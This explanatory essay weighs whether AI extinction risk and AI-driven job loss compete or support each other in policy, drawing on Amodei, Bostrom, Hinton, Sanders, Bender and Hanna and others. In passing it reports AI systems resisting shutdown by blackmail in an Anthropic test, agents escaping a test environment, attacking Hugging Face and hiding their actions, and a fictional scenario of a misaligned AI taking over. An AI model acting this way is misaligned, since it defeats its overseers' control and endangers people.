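# Extinction Risk and Job Loss from AI: Whether the Two Concerns Compete or Support Each Other in Policy

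## The two concerns and the ways they can meet

People who want governments to act on artificial intelligence (AI) usually have one of two worries. Some fear that AI more capable than any human could kill humanity or permanently take control of its future. Others fear that AI will eliminate jobs and incomes faster than workers and public programs can adjust. Some people have both fears. Campaigners, researchers and legislators disagree about whether political pressure over one concern helps or hinders action on the other.

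### Existential risk

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the usual definition of an existential risk, which is one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential to develop well. He describes four classes of such risk: humanity could go extinct, stagnate forever, reach a technologically mature future that is bad and cannot be fixed, or reach a good one and then ruin it. In debates about AI, writers mostly use the term to mean that humanity dies out, or survives but permanently loses control of its future.

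Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He classes a recession in one country as "local" and "endurable", far below an existential catastrophe, which crushes nearly all future generations. His arithmetic helps explain why some people refuse to trade one concern against the other. If Earth could support at least ten quadrillion more human lives, and future lives count as much as present ones, then cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point (one in 100 million) saves at least 100 million lives in expectation. Someone who gives less weight to people not yet born can reject this conclusion and still think extinction would be terrible for everyone now alive.

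*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes one way AI could cause such a catastrophe. A fictional American company uses AI systems to automate its AI research. Its staff find evidence that the newest system is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals they did not intend. In the "race" ending, the company continues anyway because a Chinese competitor is close behind. The system designs a successor that serves the system's goals. Officials come to rely on this successor, which is by then a superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every mental task). Once it has enough robots and factories to manage without people, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company stops in time and switches to systems it can monitor. When the scenario was published, Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year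 for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

### Economic disruption and income support

Economic disruption covers the job loss, falling wages and concentration of wealth that AI could cause within years rather than decades. *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (CitriniResearch, 2026), a mock memo from June 2028 by a small equity-research firm, alarmed financial markets in February 2026. In the memo, US unemployment has just reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its October 2026 high. Fortune (2026) summarises the cause as the mass displacement of white-collar workers, which traps the economy in a deflationary spiral. People without salaries spend less, prices fall, and firms cut more staff. CitriniResearch called this a scenario, not a prediction. Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, soon answered it with current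 economic data.

The economist Raghuram Rajan, in Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, thinks the memo was too pessimistic about how quickly AI would displace workers. Automated telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, yet the last human operator in the United States worked until the 1980s. But he also describes a worse path, in which a few AI companies pull ahead and charge high prices, and customers pay them because AI lets them cut office staff. Those staff look for work as gardeners, waiters and shop assistants, which lowers wages in these jobs. Later some retrain as plumbers or machinists, and wages fall there too, while the AI companies and their investors collect the gains. If many near-identical models compete instead, AI stays cheap, firms cut their prices and expand, and new jobs appear elsewhere. Rajan considers this milder path more likely. In his view, the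 amount of hardship therefore depends on the market for AI as well as on what AI can do.

Income support means public payments that replace or top up earnings. Unemployment insurance pays people for a limited time after they lose a job. Wage insurance replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. A universal basic income would give every adult a regular cash payment, with no work requirement or means test.

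In the United States, the states largely run unemployment insurance, so the amount and duration of benefits vary. The current standard is up to 26 weeks, according to Blake (2026), *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October 2026 could extend benefits to 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5%, a threshold that the CitriniResearch scenario passes. It is one of a series of bills in Congress on AI and jobs, and many of the others would pay for training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*.

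Other proposals go further. Monroe (*Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, 2026) argues that widespread displacement would also need other responses, and Litan (*A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*) proposes a new kind of insurance for workers displaced by AI. Any such scheme has to settle who qualifies. Rajan asks how an official would tell a worker replaced by AI from one whose employer had a bad year. He expects this difficulty to lead to calls for generous unemployment support whatever the cause of the job loss, as a first step toward a universal basic income. He thinks employers who still need people would then have to offer higher wages to draw them back to work, and would create fewer jobs.

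### Four separate questions

The question of whether the two concerns compete or complement each other combines at least four questions, and the evidence for each is different.

The two concerns may compete for attention. Newspapers have limited space and voters keep only a few issues in mind, so a story about layoffs might displace one about extinction. This is an example of crowding out, in which one issue takes the attention, money or legislative time that another would have received. But people who worry about their jobs might also become readier to believe that AI is dangerous in other ways. Surveys and experiments can test this.

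Public attention doesn't guarantee money or legislative time, since an issue can fill the news for a year without producing a law. A pause, meaning a legally enforced halt to the development of more capable AI, would cost the government little directly, while a universal basic income would cost a great deal. The two need not draw on the same budget, but they do need time from the same committees and staff. Legislators can try to save time by bundling measures for different problems into one bill or campaign, but opponents of one measure may then block the rest.

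One harm might also cause the other. In what researchers call gradual disempowerment, AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, and humanity loses its influence step by step without a sudden takeover. If that account is right, job loss is an early stage of an existential catastrophe. A weaker link is that the two harms might share a cause. The same AI systems might displace workers and escape human control, without unemployment making the loss of control more likely. Relieving unemployment could interrupt gradual disempowerment, but it would not address a shared cause.

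A pause in AI development might reduce both extinction risk and job loss, since it would delay the systems that could overpower people and those that could replace most workers. Companies could still cut jobs with the AI they already had. An AI-use tax (on computing power, model output or AI revenue) could pay for income support and might slow the spread of AI by making it more expensive. Income support without such a tax would help the unemployed but would not change AI development.

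Answering yes to one question does not settle the others. For example, someone might think that the two concerns compete fiercely for headlines but that a single law could still reduce both dangers. It is also possible to be sure that job loss leads to disempowerment and see no measure that would stop either.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

Researchers long called job loss a near-term issue and extinction a long-term one. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that these words run together four things: how advanced the AI in question is, when its effects arrive, how certain they are, and how extreme. Each is a matter of degree. The two concerns do not line up neatly on all four:

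| Dimension | Economic disruption | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of the AI | Current systems could cause some; mass job loss would probably take much better ones | Much more advanced than current systems |
| Timing of the effects | Possibly within a few years | Possibly within a few years |
| Certainty | Pace and size unknown | Experts dispute whether it is a real danger at all |
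| Extremity | Severe, but societies can usually recover | Everyone, permanently |

The old labels fail most plainly in the row on timing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and they place the danger of losing control of AI in the same period. Mass job loss is also uncertain, even though it is called "near-term". Blake noted that widespread unemployment from AI had not appeared by October 2026, and Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* describes how fast and how large job losses will be as uncertain, while urging governments to act anyway.

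Prunkl and Whittlestone give an example of the confusion the labels caused. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, although Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. The argument over dates obscured their actual disagreement, which was about whether work on the problem was important and feasible yet. The labels also left a gap in research. Researchers working on current systems tended to study immediate effects, so few people asked whether today's AI might produce inequalities that last for generations.

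### How the split arose

*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) traces the division to the early decades of AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good warned of machines that would improve themselves and far surpass human intelligence. When early predictions of human-level AI failed, most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems and came to see talk of superintelligence as a threat to their respectability. Rapid progress in deep learning and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* later revived the question. A backlash followed, and in 2016 Kate Crawford of Microsoft wrote in The New York Times that worry about superintelligence distracted people from discrimination by existing systems, an early form of what is now called the distraction argument.

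Baum named the two camps "futurists" and "presentists". He listed labor market disruption as one of several presentist issues, alongside military robots and the safety of self-driving cars. Crawford's main subject was inequality and bias. The academic split was therefore never quite a dispute between jobs and extinction, so its history is only a partial guide to the present dispute. Baum proposed looking for activities that served both camps, such as research on making any AI more beneficial, so that they could stop arguing about which kind of AI mattered more.

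A year later, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) called the divide a mistake. It argued that policies and collaborations for current problems could shape what happens much later, so researchers focused on the distant future had reason to care about them. It added that people working on privacy or bias could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning. *Bridging the Gap* (Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, 2021) made the more modest proposal that the two camps could support the same policies while still disagreeing about the reasons.

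These appeals did not prevent a larger quarrel in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Other researchers on AI's harms objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and overlooked damage that companies were already doing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas tried to calm the dispute in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (2024), which they first circulated in 2023. They described the two camps, which they called Ethics and Alignment, as stereotypes. Many people fit neither, they argued, and both camps wanted stronger regulation and did not trust technology companies to police themselves.

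Bristow and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to a question of fact rather than to misunderstanding. The question is how likely people are to build autonomous AI they cannot control. Someone who thinks this nearly impossible will see money spent on preventing it as wasted, while someone who expects it will see most other spending on AI as irrelevant. Bristow and colleagues' suggestions included institutions with separate teams for separate harms and empirical tests of whether the camps compete for money and attention.

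Researchers have remained divided despite these efforts. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analyzed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. About 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the links between safety and ethics. However, the study sorted papers largely by keywords, and about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both fields. Co-authorship also doesn't show who would support the same law.

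### The positions in the present debate

By 2026 the argument had moved from research agendas to bills and budgets. Some people see no need to choose between extinction risk and job loss and want governments to act on both. Critics argue that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI does now. Some of those who fear extinction most have the reverse complaint, that a jobs agenda will push the graver danger aside because it is easier to sell to voters. Others think the two dangers are one, because people whose work nobody needs may also lose their political power.

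People also disagree about timing and tactics. Forecasters differ on whether mass job loss will come early enough to serve as a warning. People who otherwise agree are split over income support. Some expect it to buy off a public that would have demanded limits on AI, while others expect people with a secure income to be freer to demand them. Campaigners who accept that both dangers are serious still argue over whether to address them in the same bill.

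## The case for acting on both at once

Some of the best-known people in AI and in US politics want governments to act on extinction risk and job loss together. They can hold this view even if they see the two as separate problems, as long as they think each danger is likely enough and bad enough to prepare for, and that preparing for one leaves enough time and money to prepare for the other. They disagree a good deal about how to prepare.

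### Amodei's five risks

The most detailed case is *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay of about 20,000 words by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company. He asks the reader to imagine that a new country appears around 2027, with 50 million inhabitants who are all far more capable than any Nobel laureate and think ten times as fast as ordinary people. The country stands for what he calls powerful AI, meaning millions of copies of a model that outperforms the best humans in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. He then lists what a national security adviser should fear from such a country.

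| Risk | What could happen | Amodei's main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | AI systems act on aims of their own and overpower humanity | Better training methods, research into how models work inside, monitoring, laws that make companies disclose their safety practices |
| Misuse for destruction | A terrorist or a disturbed individual uses AI to make a biological weapon | Filters on dangerous answers, screening of orders for synthetic genes, medical defenses, disclosure laws and later narrower rules |
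| Misuse for seizing power | A government or company uses AI to dominate its own people or other countries | No sales of advanced chips to China, limits on surveillance and propaganda at home, close scrutiny of AI companies |
| Economic disruption | Mass unemployment, with wealth in very few hands | Better data, reassigning staff instead of laying them off, philanthropy, progressive taxes |
| Indirect effects | Very fast scientific change upsets society in ways nobody foresaw | Mostly AI itself, used to anticipate problems |

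Amodei defines economic disruption as the harm that remains if the new country has no hostile aims, nobody misuses it, and it simply takes part in the world economy. He would still worry about this harm even if people had already dealt with the security risks.

Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he defends that forecast in the essay. Some critics thought he was committing the "lump of labor" fallacy, which assumes that an economy has a fixed amount of work. When machines took over farm work, people moved to factories and later to offices. Amodei gives four reasons to expect worse this time. AI is improving faster than people can retrain. It covers most mental skills at once, so a graduate who loses out to it in finance will also have to compete with it in consulting and law. It tends to overtake weaker workers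 first, and retraining may not help people who are held back by their general ability. New machines usually have gaps that leave work for humans, but AI developers often close such gaps within months.

Economists also point to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Amodei replies that if AI is thousands of times more productive than a person, the small cost of dealing with that person could wipe out the gain, and that wages might be very low even where some work remained. He concedes that many companies will adopt AI slowly, which is why his range for job losses extends to five years, although he thought in January that powerful AI might be one or two years away.

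Amodei thinks AI could well escape human control, and that this risk is worth making sacrifices to reduce. He rejects the claim that a model trained to obey could never turn on humans, partly because of Anthropic's own tests. In one experiment, the company's model Claude was told that it was about to be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch. He also rejects the claim that powerful AI will inevitably seek power, which he thinks rests on abstract reasoning about a technology that keeps surprising its builders.

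Near the end he gives people who care only about extinction a reason to take job loss seriously. He writes that unemployment and concentrated wealth may mean society has to face the other dangers amid public anger and perhaps civil unrest. The government would then have to make its hardest decisions about AI safety while trying to keep order.

### From disclosure to a slower pace

Amodei asked more of governments as 2026 went on. In January he wanted disclosure laws like California's SB 53, followed by stricter rules if evidence of danger grew. For the economy he suggested progressive taxes, either general or aimed at AI companies, and told billionaires that if they did not support a good version, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob".

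By June he thought disclosure was no longer enough. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed that qualified outsiders test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research. The government could then block a model that failed, much as US aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. In the same essay he asked for better statistics on job losses, wage insurance, and tax incentives for employers who keep their staff. If demand for human work fell permanently, he would add long-term income support, perhaps a universal basic income funded by taxes on AI companies or on capital gains. Fortune reported a $200 million commitment from Anthropic at the same time, with few details.

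Anthropic (2026) also published an economic policy framework, which recommends that governments prepare when unemployment is around 5% and expand temporary support when it is around 10%. At around 10%, Anthropic would also accept regulation that slows how quickly companies replace workers, provided it binds every firm. It cites the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argue that when a technology causes large disruption and governments can compensate the losers only imperfectly, it may be better to steer or stagger its introduction. So Anthropic had endorsed slowing the use of AI for economic reasons some months before Amodei called for slowing its development for safety reasons.

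That call came in September. In January, Amodei had written that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) reversed much of that position because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Isaac's *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (2026), in The New York Times, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all agreed on the need for a slower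 pace.

In September, Amodei still listed serious economic disruption among AI's dangers, alongside loss of control and misuse. He also argued that a slower pace would give the public time to decide how it wants AI to be used. But he does not support a pause. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might develop the technology first and he expects great benefits from it.

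### Others who hold both views

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI. In May 2024 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that he had advised officials in Downing Street to consider a universal basic income, because he expected AI to take many routine jobs while the extra wealth went to the rich. That December, on BBC Radio 4, he estimated a 10 to 20% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years. He doubted that the profit motive would make companies careful, and wanted governments to force them to do more safety research.

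Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, connects the two concerns through ownership. He objects that a handful of very rich people are deciding how AI develops, while the workers it may replace and everyone else who would suffer if it escaped control have little say. In October 2025 his staff on the Senate's labor committee estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. His proposals for workers include a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and a tax on companies that replace people with machines. In December 2025 he called for a halt to data center construction so that democracy could catch up, and in 2026 he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Sanders's case depends more on who is in charge of AI than Hinton's does, because Hinton fears the systems themselves, even if their owners mean well.

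A few researchers have also tried to bring the subjects together. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) criticizes AI safety research for concentrating on dangerous capabilities and doing comparatively little on economic harm. It warns that AI able to do most human work could shrink governments' tax revenue, lower living standards and leave citizens with less power. It proposes a surcharge on the use of AI models, collected at the point of sale.

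### Why one belief does not count against the other

Suppose an advocate thinks there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction this decade and a 40% chance that it causes severe job loss. The 40% is invented for this example, but the 10% is an estimate that Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, attributed to a safety researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic.

These two beliefs are compatible. If the events are independent, there is a 4% chance of both, a 6% chance of extinction without severe job loss, and a 36% chance of severe job loss without extinction. They are probably not independent, since faster progress in AI would make both more likely. But even if every future that ends in extinction also includes severe job loss, the advocate must still accept a 30% chance of severe job loss without extinction. Someone who takes both figures seriously therefore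 has good reason to prepare for severe job loss in a world where humanity survives.

Evidence for one danger will often be evidence for the other. A model that can run a company's accounts unsupervised is closer both to replacing accountants and to acting in ways its owners cannot check. But if AI stopped improving at roughly the level of a competent office worker, job loss would become more likely relative to extinction. If it went from there to superintelligence in a few months, companies might have little time to lay anyone off.

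The combined view also draws on the logic of insurance. People insure their homes against fire without expecting one, and they don't cancel the policy when they buy health insurance. Anthropic applies this reasoning to work, arguing that nobody can know which economic future will arrive, so governments should now adopt the measures that make sense in all of them and design the rest in advance. It would give Americans investment accounts before any crisis is visible, because the money needs years to grow. Amodei similarly wants to lay the groundwork for stricter safety rules before anyone knows whether they will be necessary.

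Insurance costs money, though, and the comparison does not justify every precaution. Amodei himself warns that regulation can destroy economic value and burden people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right. The argument is strongest for cheap preparations, such as better statistics, working payment systems and trained inspectors, and weaker for a permanent basic income or a long halt to AI development, which would be expensive even if the danger never came.

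A further argument is that different people would do the work. Engineers and security specialists would test models under Amodei's June proposal, while labor economists, tax officials and the state agencies that pay unemployment benefits would handle the response to job loss. Replacing a state's old benefits software, for example, would not take biological weapons experts away from their work. This argument is convincing once the laws exist, but until then the two programs still compete for legislators' time, and Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act on anything.

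The moral argument depends less on the odds. If a government prevented extinction but left a third of its workers without an income, it would still have failed those workers. Amodei makes a similar argument when he defends higher taxes on "basic moral grounds", and Anthropic accepts responsibility for responding to any job losses AI causes. A person can think extinction is far worse than unemployment and still believe that the unemployed are owed help.

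### Dividing 100 hours

An advocate with consistent beliefs about both risks must still decide how to spend their time. Suppose they have 100 hours to give and think a given number of hours would remove the same fraction of either risk. They judge extinction to be 12 times as bad as severe job loss, or 1,200 points of harm compared with 100. They put the probability of severe job loss at 40% and of extinction at 10%, so the expected harm is 40 points from job loss and 120 from extinction, which is three times as much.

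The best division of hours depends on how much each additional hour achieves. With diminishing returns, earlier hours achieve more than later ones, because the advocate starts with the most receptive legislators and the easiest arguments. A simple model of this uses square roots. If *s* is the share of hours spent on extinction, the total score is 120√*s* + 40√(1 − *s*), and the first 25 hours on a problem achieve half of what 100 would. With constant returns, every hour achieves the same amount. With rising returns, modeled here by squaring the shares, 50 hours achieve only a quarter of what 100 would.

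| Hours on extinction / job loss | Diminishing returns | Constant returns | Rising returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 90 / 10 | 126 | 112 | 98 |
| 50 / 50 | 113 | 80 | 40 |
| 0 / 100 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Splitting time between the two problems does the most good only in the column for diminishing returns, where the best split is 90 percent on extinction risk and 10 percent on job loss. At that split, one more hour would do equal good on either problem. An even split does less good than ignoring job loss altogether, so diminishing returns alone don't justify treating the two concerns equally. When returns are constant or rising, the advocate does the most good by spending every hour on extinction risk.

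The best split depends on how much worse extinction is than severe job loss. If it were only four times as bad, the best split under diminishing returns would be even. If it were 40 times as bad, job loss would get about one hour. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's arithmetic about quadrillions of future lives would give job loss almost no time. But the advocate might also find that an hour on job loss removes three times as large a share of the risk as an hour on extinction, perhaps because a benefits bill already has sponsors. That would bring the split back to even.

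Returns also differ between one person and a movement. A hundred hours is a tiny share of the work done by thousands of campaigners, so a single advocate barely uses up the good opportunities and faces roughly constant returns. Those returns may even rise, since it takes weeks to learn how unemployment insurance works or to earn a senator's trust. The movement as a whole does use up its best opportunities, so it can sensibly divide its effort between the two concerns while nearly everyone in it specializes. Khanna's message about the 10% estimate was specialized in this way and made no proposals about jobs. He called for a federal AI agency, certification of models before release, criminal penalties for releasing uncertified ones, liability backed by compulsory insurance, and congressional hearings with protection for whistleblowers.

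### Whether income support is pointless if everyone dies

If extinction and job loss are independent, the advocate's 10% estimate of extinction lowers the expected value of preparing for job loss by at most a tenth. Benefit payments can't help anyone after extinction, but people who lost their jobs some years earlier would have had the income in the meantime.

The objection is stronger for people who think extinction is more likely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 90% must put the chance that humanity survives and faces severe job loss at 10% or less, and so has little reason to spend scarce effort on job loss. Much of the disagreement between people who want to act on both problems and people who want to drop the jobs agenda comes from their different estimates of the chance of extinction.

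Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, makes a better version of the objection in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He calls Amodei's account of job loss "solid" but thinks the proposed remedies would mostly delay the problem a little. He agrees that redistribution on a huge scale could make everyone comfortable, but only if humans are still alive and in control. He also doubts that any distribution of wealth would restore the leverage ordinary people lose when the economy no longer needs their work. He would worry less about billionaires than about AI systems that gain wealth and influence by taking part in the economy.

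Even if Mowshowitz is right that income support is worth something only if somebody also keeps AI under control, governments need not wait for that before they prepare. Pensions and schools also depend on humanity surviving, and payment systems take a long time to build. Anthropic notes that many US states still pay unemployment benefits through outdated software, which couldn't handle the volume of claims during the pandemic and took months to adapt to emergency extensions. Mowshowitz's point about leverage is harder to answer, and it counts against anyone who presents a basic income as a full solution.

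### Whether to trust warnings from the people building it

Amodei warns about mass unemployment and extinction while his company sells AI that does office work and builds increasingly capable models. Quartz noted that his January essay "also reads as a positioning statement" by the head of a leading AI company. In an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he accused the industry of lying about AI's risks for too long.

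A commercial motive does not make a warning false, but it is a good reason to look closely at the proposed remedies. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought the remedies were the best reason to read Amodei's January essay. Several of them would cost Anthropic money, including taxes on AI companies and a government power to block its products. Other positions Amodei takes are easier for the company to accept, such as his support for rules that bind all competitors equally and his consistent opposition to a pause.

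Mowshowitz welcomes the January essay as a sincere effort to alert people who have not thought much about AI, but he thinks its caution serves the industry. Amodei writes of "autonomy risks" where he could have written that AI might take over and kill everyone, which makes the danger easy to ignore. Mowshowitz also accuses him of attacking a straw man by saying that pessimists assume an AI that pursues a single narrow goal to the exclusion of everything else. He quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of AI takeover, that the number of goals makes no difference because power is useful to a system with a hundred goals just as it is to a system with one. Mowshowitz is angriest about the ending, where Amodei, after describing a threat to the whole species, says he can see a path only to "a slight moderation" in AI development.

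His change of mind in September answered part of that complaint, but not everyone was satisfied. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson responded with a column headlined *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026). In November Amodei defended building the technology at all. He argued that the size of the risk depends on how developers behave, and that a careful company at the front of the field can pull the others toward better practice because job candidates and customers reward such practice. He calls this a "race to the top". He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

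Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic leads its competitors to copy both its safety practices and its rush toward superintelligence. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even the best current safety practices far from adequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still set a good example. This is a strong argument against relying on Anthropic to choose how fast AI should advance. It doesn't undermine the combined view, since Hinton and Sanders reached their versions of it without running an AI company.

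## The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Anyone who wants governments to act on both dangers has to assume that legislators, journalists and voters can attend to both. Critics of the extinction debate often doubt this. They say that while officials discuss superintelligence, companies go on selling AI that leads police to arrest the wrong people, helps teenagers make fake nude pictures of classmates and gives employers an excuse to cut pay. The distraction argument began as a complaint about bias and surveillance, but its best-known advocates also say that talk of extinction hides harm to workers. If they are right, campaigns about extinction hurt people whose jobs AI threatens.

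### The argument in steps

Most versions of the argument appeared in interviews and opinion pieces. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restated it as premises and a conclusion. They drew on a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, a blog post by David Thorstad, and remarks by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and by Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch. In their version:

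1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - It lets technology executives dominate public debate on AI policy while they ask to regulate themselves.
   - It lets AI companies steer public debate toward future risks.
   - It leads politicians to aim their bills at AI that might exist later.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harms AI does today.
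3. Therefore it distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, but the premises are strong claims. For both to be true, talk of extinction must have made executives prominent in AI policy, and their prominence must have left people worse protected against present harms. Their prominence alone does not establish either claim.

Calling talk of extinction a distraction also implies that it deserves less attention than it gets. A doctor who leaves a patient with a sprained wrist to restart another patient's heart has not been distracted. Critics therefore need this further claim, which the list above leaves out. Many of them hold it because they think AI cannot cause extinction.

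### Bender and Hanna

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, are the argument's best-known advocates. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) begins with a meeting in Washington in late 2023, where Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked researchers, company staff and civil society groups for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call such figures fantasy and think the figures appeal to powerful people who like to "imagine themselves as heroes out to save humanity".

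Bender and Hanna contrast estimates of p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, with harms that have already happened. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters because facial recognition software had matched his driver's license photo to footage of another man stealing. In 2023 police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours after a similar error. The Israeli military used an AI system to widen its list of bombing targets in Gaza. Bender and Hanna call talk of p(doom) "a ruse" that leaves people too distracted to notice such harms.

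Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* makes the case about work most directly. It says employers lay people off from stable jobs and then hire them back at lower pay to correct what the software produces. Fear of this helped cause the Hollywood actors' and writers' strikes. In 2023, AI companies met President Biden and made voluntary promises that hinted at apocalyptic threats but did little about the harms people already faced.

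Bender told KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* that people who expect AI to kill everyone and people who expect it to solve every problem hold nearly the same view. She said both groups think powerful AI is imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about the outcome.

This position differs from Amodei's even on jobs. The cover text of *The AI Con* treats the fear that AI will replace all our jobs as another symptom of hype. Bender and Hanna expect AI to make jobs worse rather than end work. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble Not the Apocalypse* goes further, accusing corporations of using the threat of replacement to make workers accept lower pay and more intensive work. It argues that the real danger to millions of jobs is the crash that would follow if the AI investment boom collapsed. Someone who believes this has little reason to support a universal basic income designed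 for a world without work. A union contract, or unemployment insurance that can cope with an ordinary recession, would address these concerns better.

Bender and Hanna finished their book in late 2024, and *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review, says its account of what AI can do would have suited the systems of 2020. That criticism became harder to answer in 2026, when OpenAI's agents, which had been explicitly told to stay off the internet, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, communicating with one another and trying to hide what they had done. After that, it is difficult to call loss of control a pure fantasy. But the cases of Williams and Woodruff, and the demand that someone answer for them, do not depend on AI being weak.

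### Warnings that help the seller

The argument for the first effect on the list, more hype and investment, owes much to Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech. In 2021 he coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". A blog post titled *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the idea to the writer Cory Doctorow's remarks on Meta. Investors back Meta partly because they believe its technology is uncannily good at making people buy things, so a critic who warns that Meta can control minds is repeating the company's sales pitch.

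The British writer Richard Seymour applies this to extinction in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He thinks the researchers who give these warnings are sincere, but argues that a sincere warning can still work as advertising, because a machine that could end the human race sounds worth enormous investment. He adds that fear of dangerous AI was part of the reason for founding OpenAI in 2015, as a rival to DeepMind. The reasoning was that if careful people did not build the technology, reckless people would. Amodei defends Anthropic's place at the front of the field in much the same way.

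Seymour also rejects the theory behind the warnings. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. In his view, researchers describe its regular behavior as a "goal" because this helps them predict it, and then treat the description as a cause that could produce further goals, such as staying switched on. His warning against loose language is fair, but a system that reliably resists being shut down is a problem for its operators whether or not it has goals of its own.

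Vinsel's idea explains who gains from a warning. As with Amodei's warnings, that does not make it false.

### AlgorithmWatch's version

A more moderate version comes from AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group that investigates automated decisions in Europe. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to longtermism, which they define as the idea that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions.

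Loi and colleagues object to calculations like Bostrom's, in which future lives outweigh anything that affects only people alive today. In such a calculation, the harm to a person wrongly denied a loan or a job always counts for less. Loi and colleagues accept that work on present risks and work on future risks could in theory inform each other. They think this can't happen when one side uses a method that makes the other side's concerns negligible before anyone has examined them. They also deny that human dignity is a quantity that enough future lives could outweigh.

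Loi and colleagues also suspect that the method overlooks a route to disaster that they consider about as plausible as misaligned AI. Human rights violations can weaken democracy, weak democracies cooperate badly, and countries that cannot cooperate may fail to prevent a catastrophe. Loi and colleagues think longtermists neglect this route because it is harder to model, though they admit that nobody has yet measured how common this bias is.

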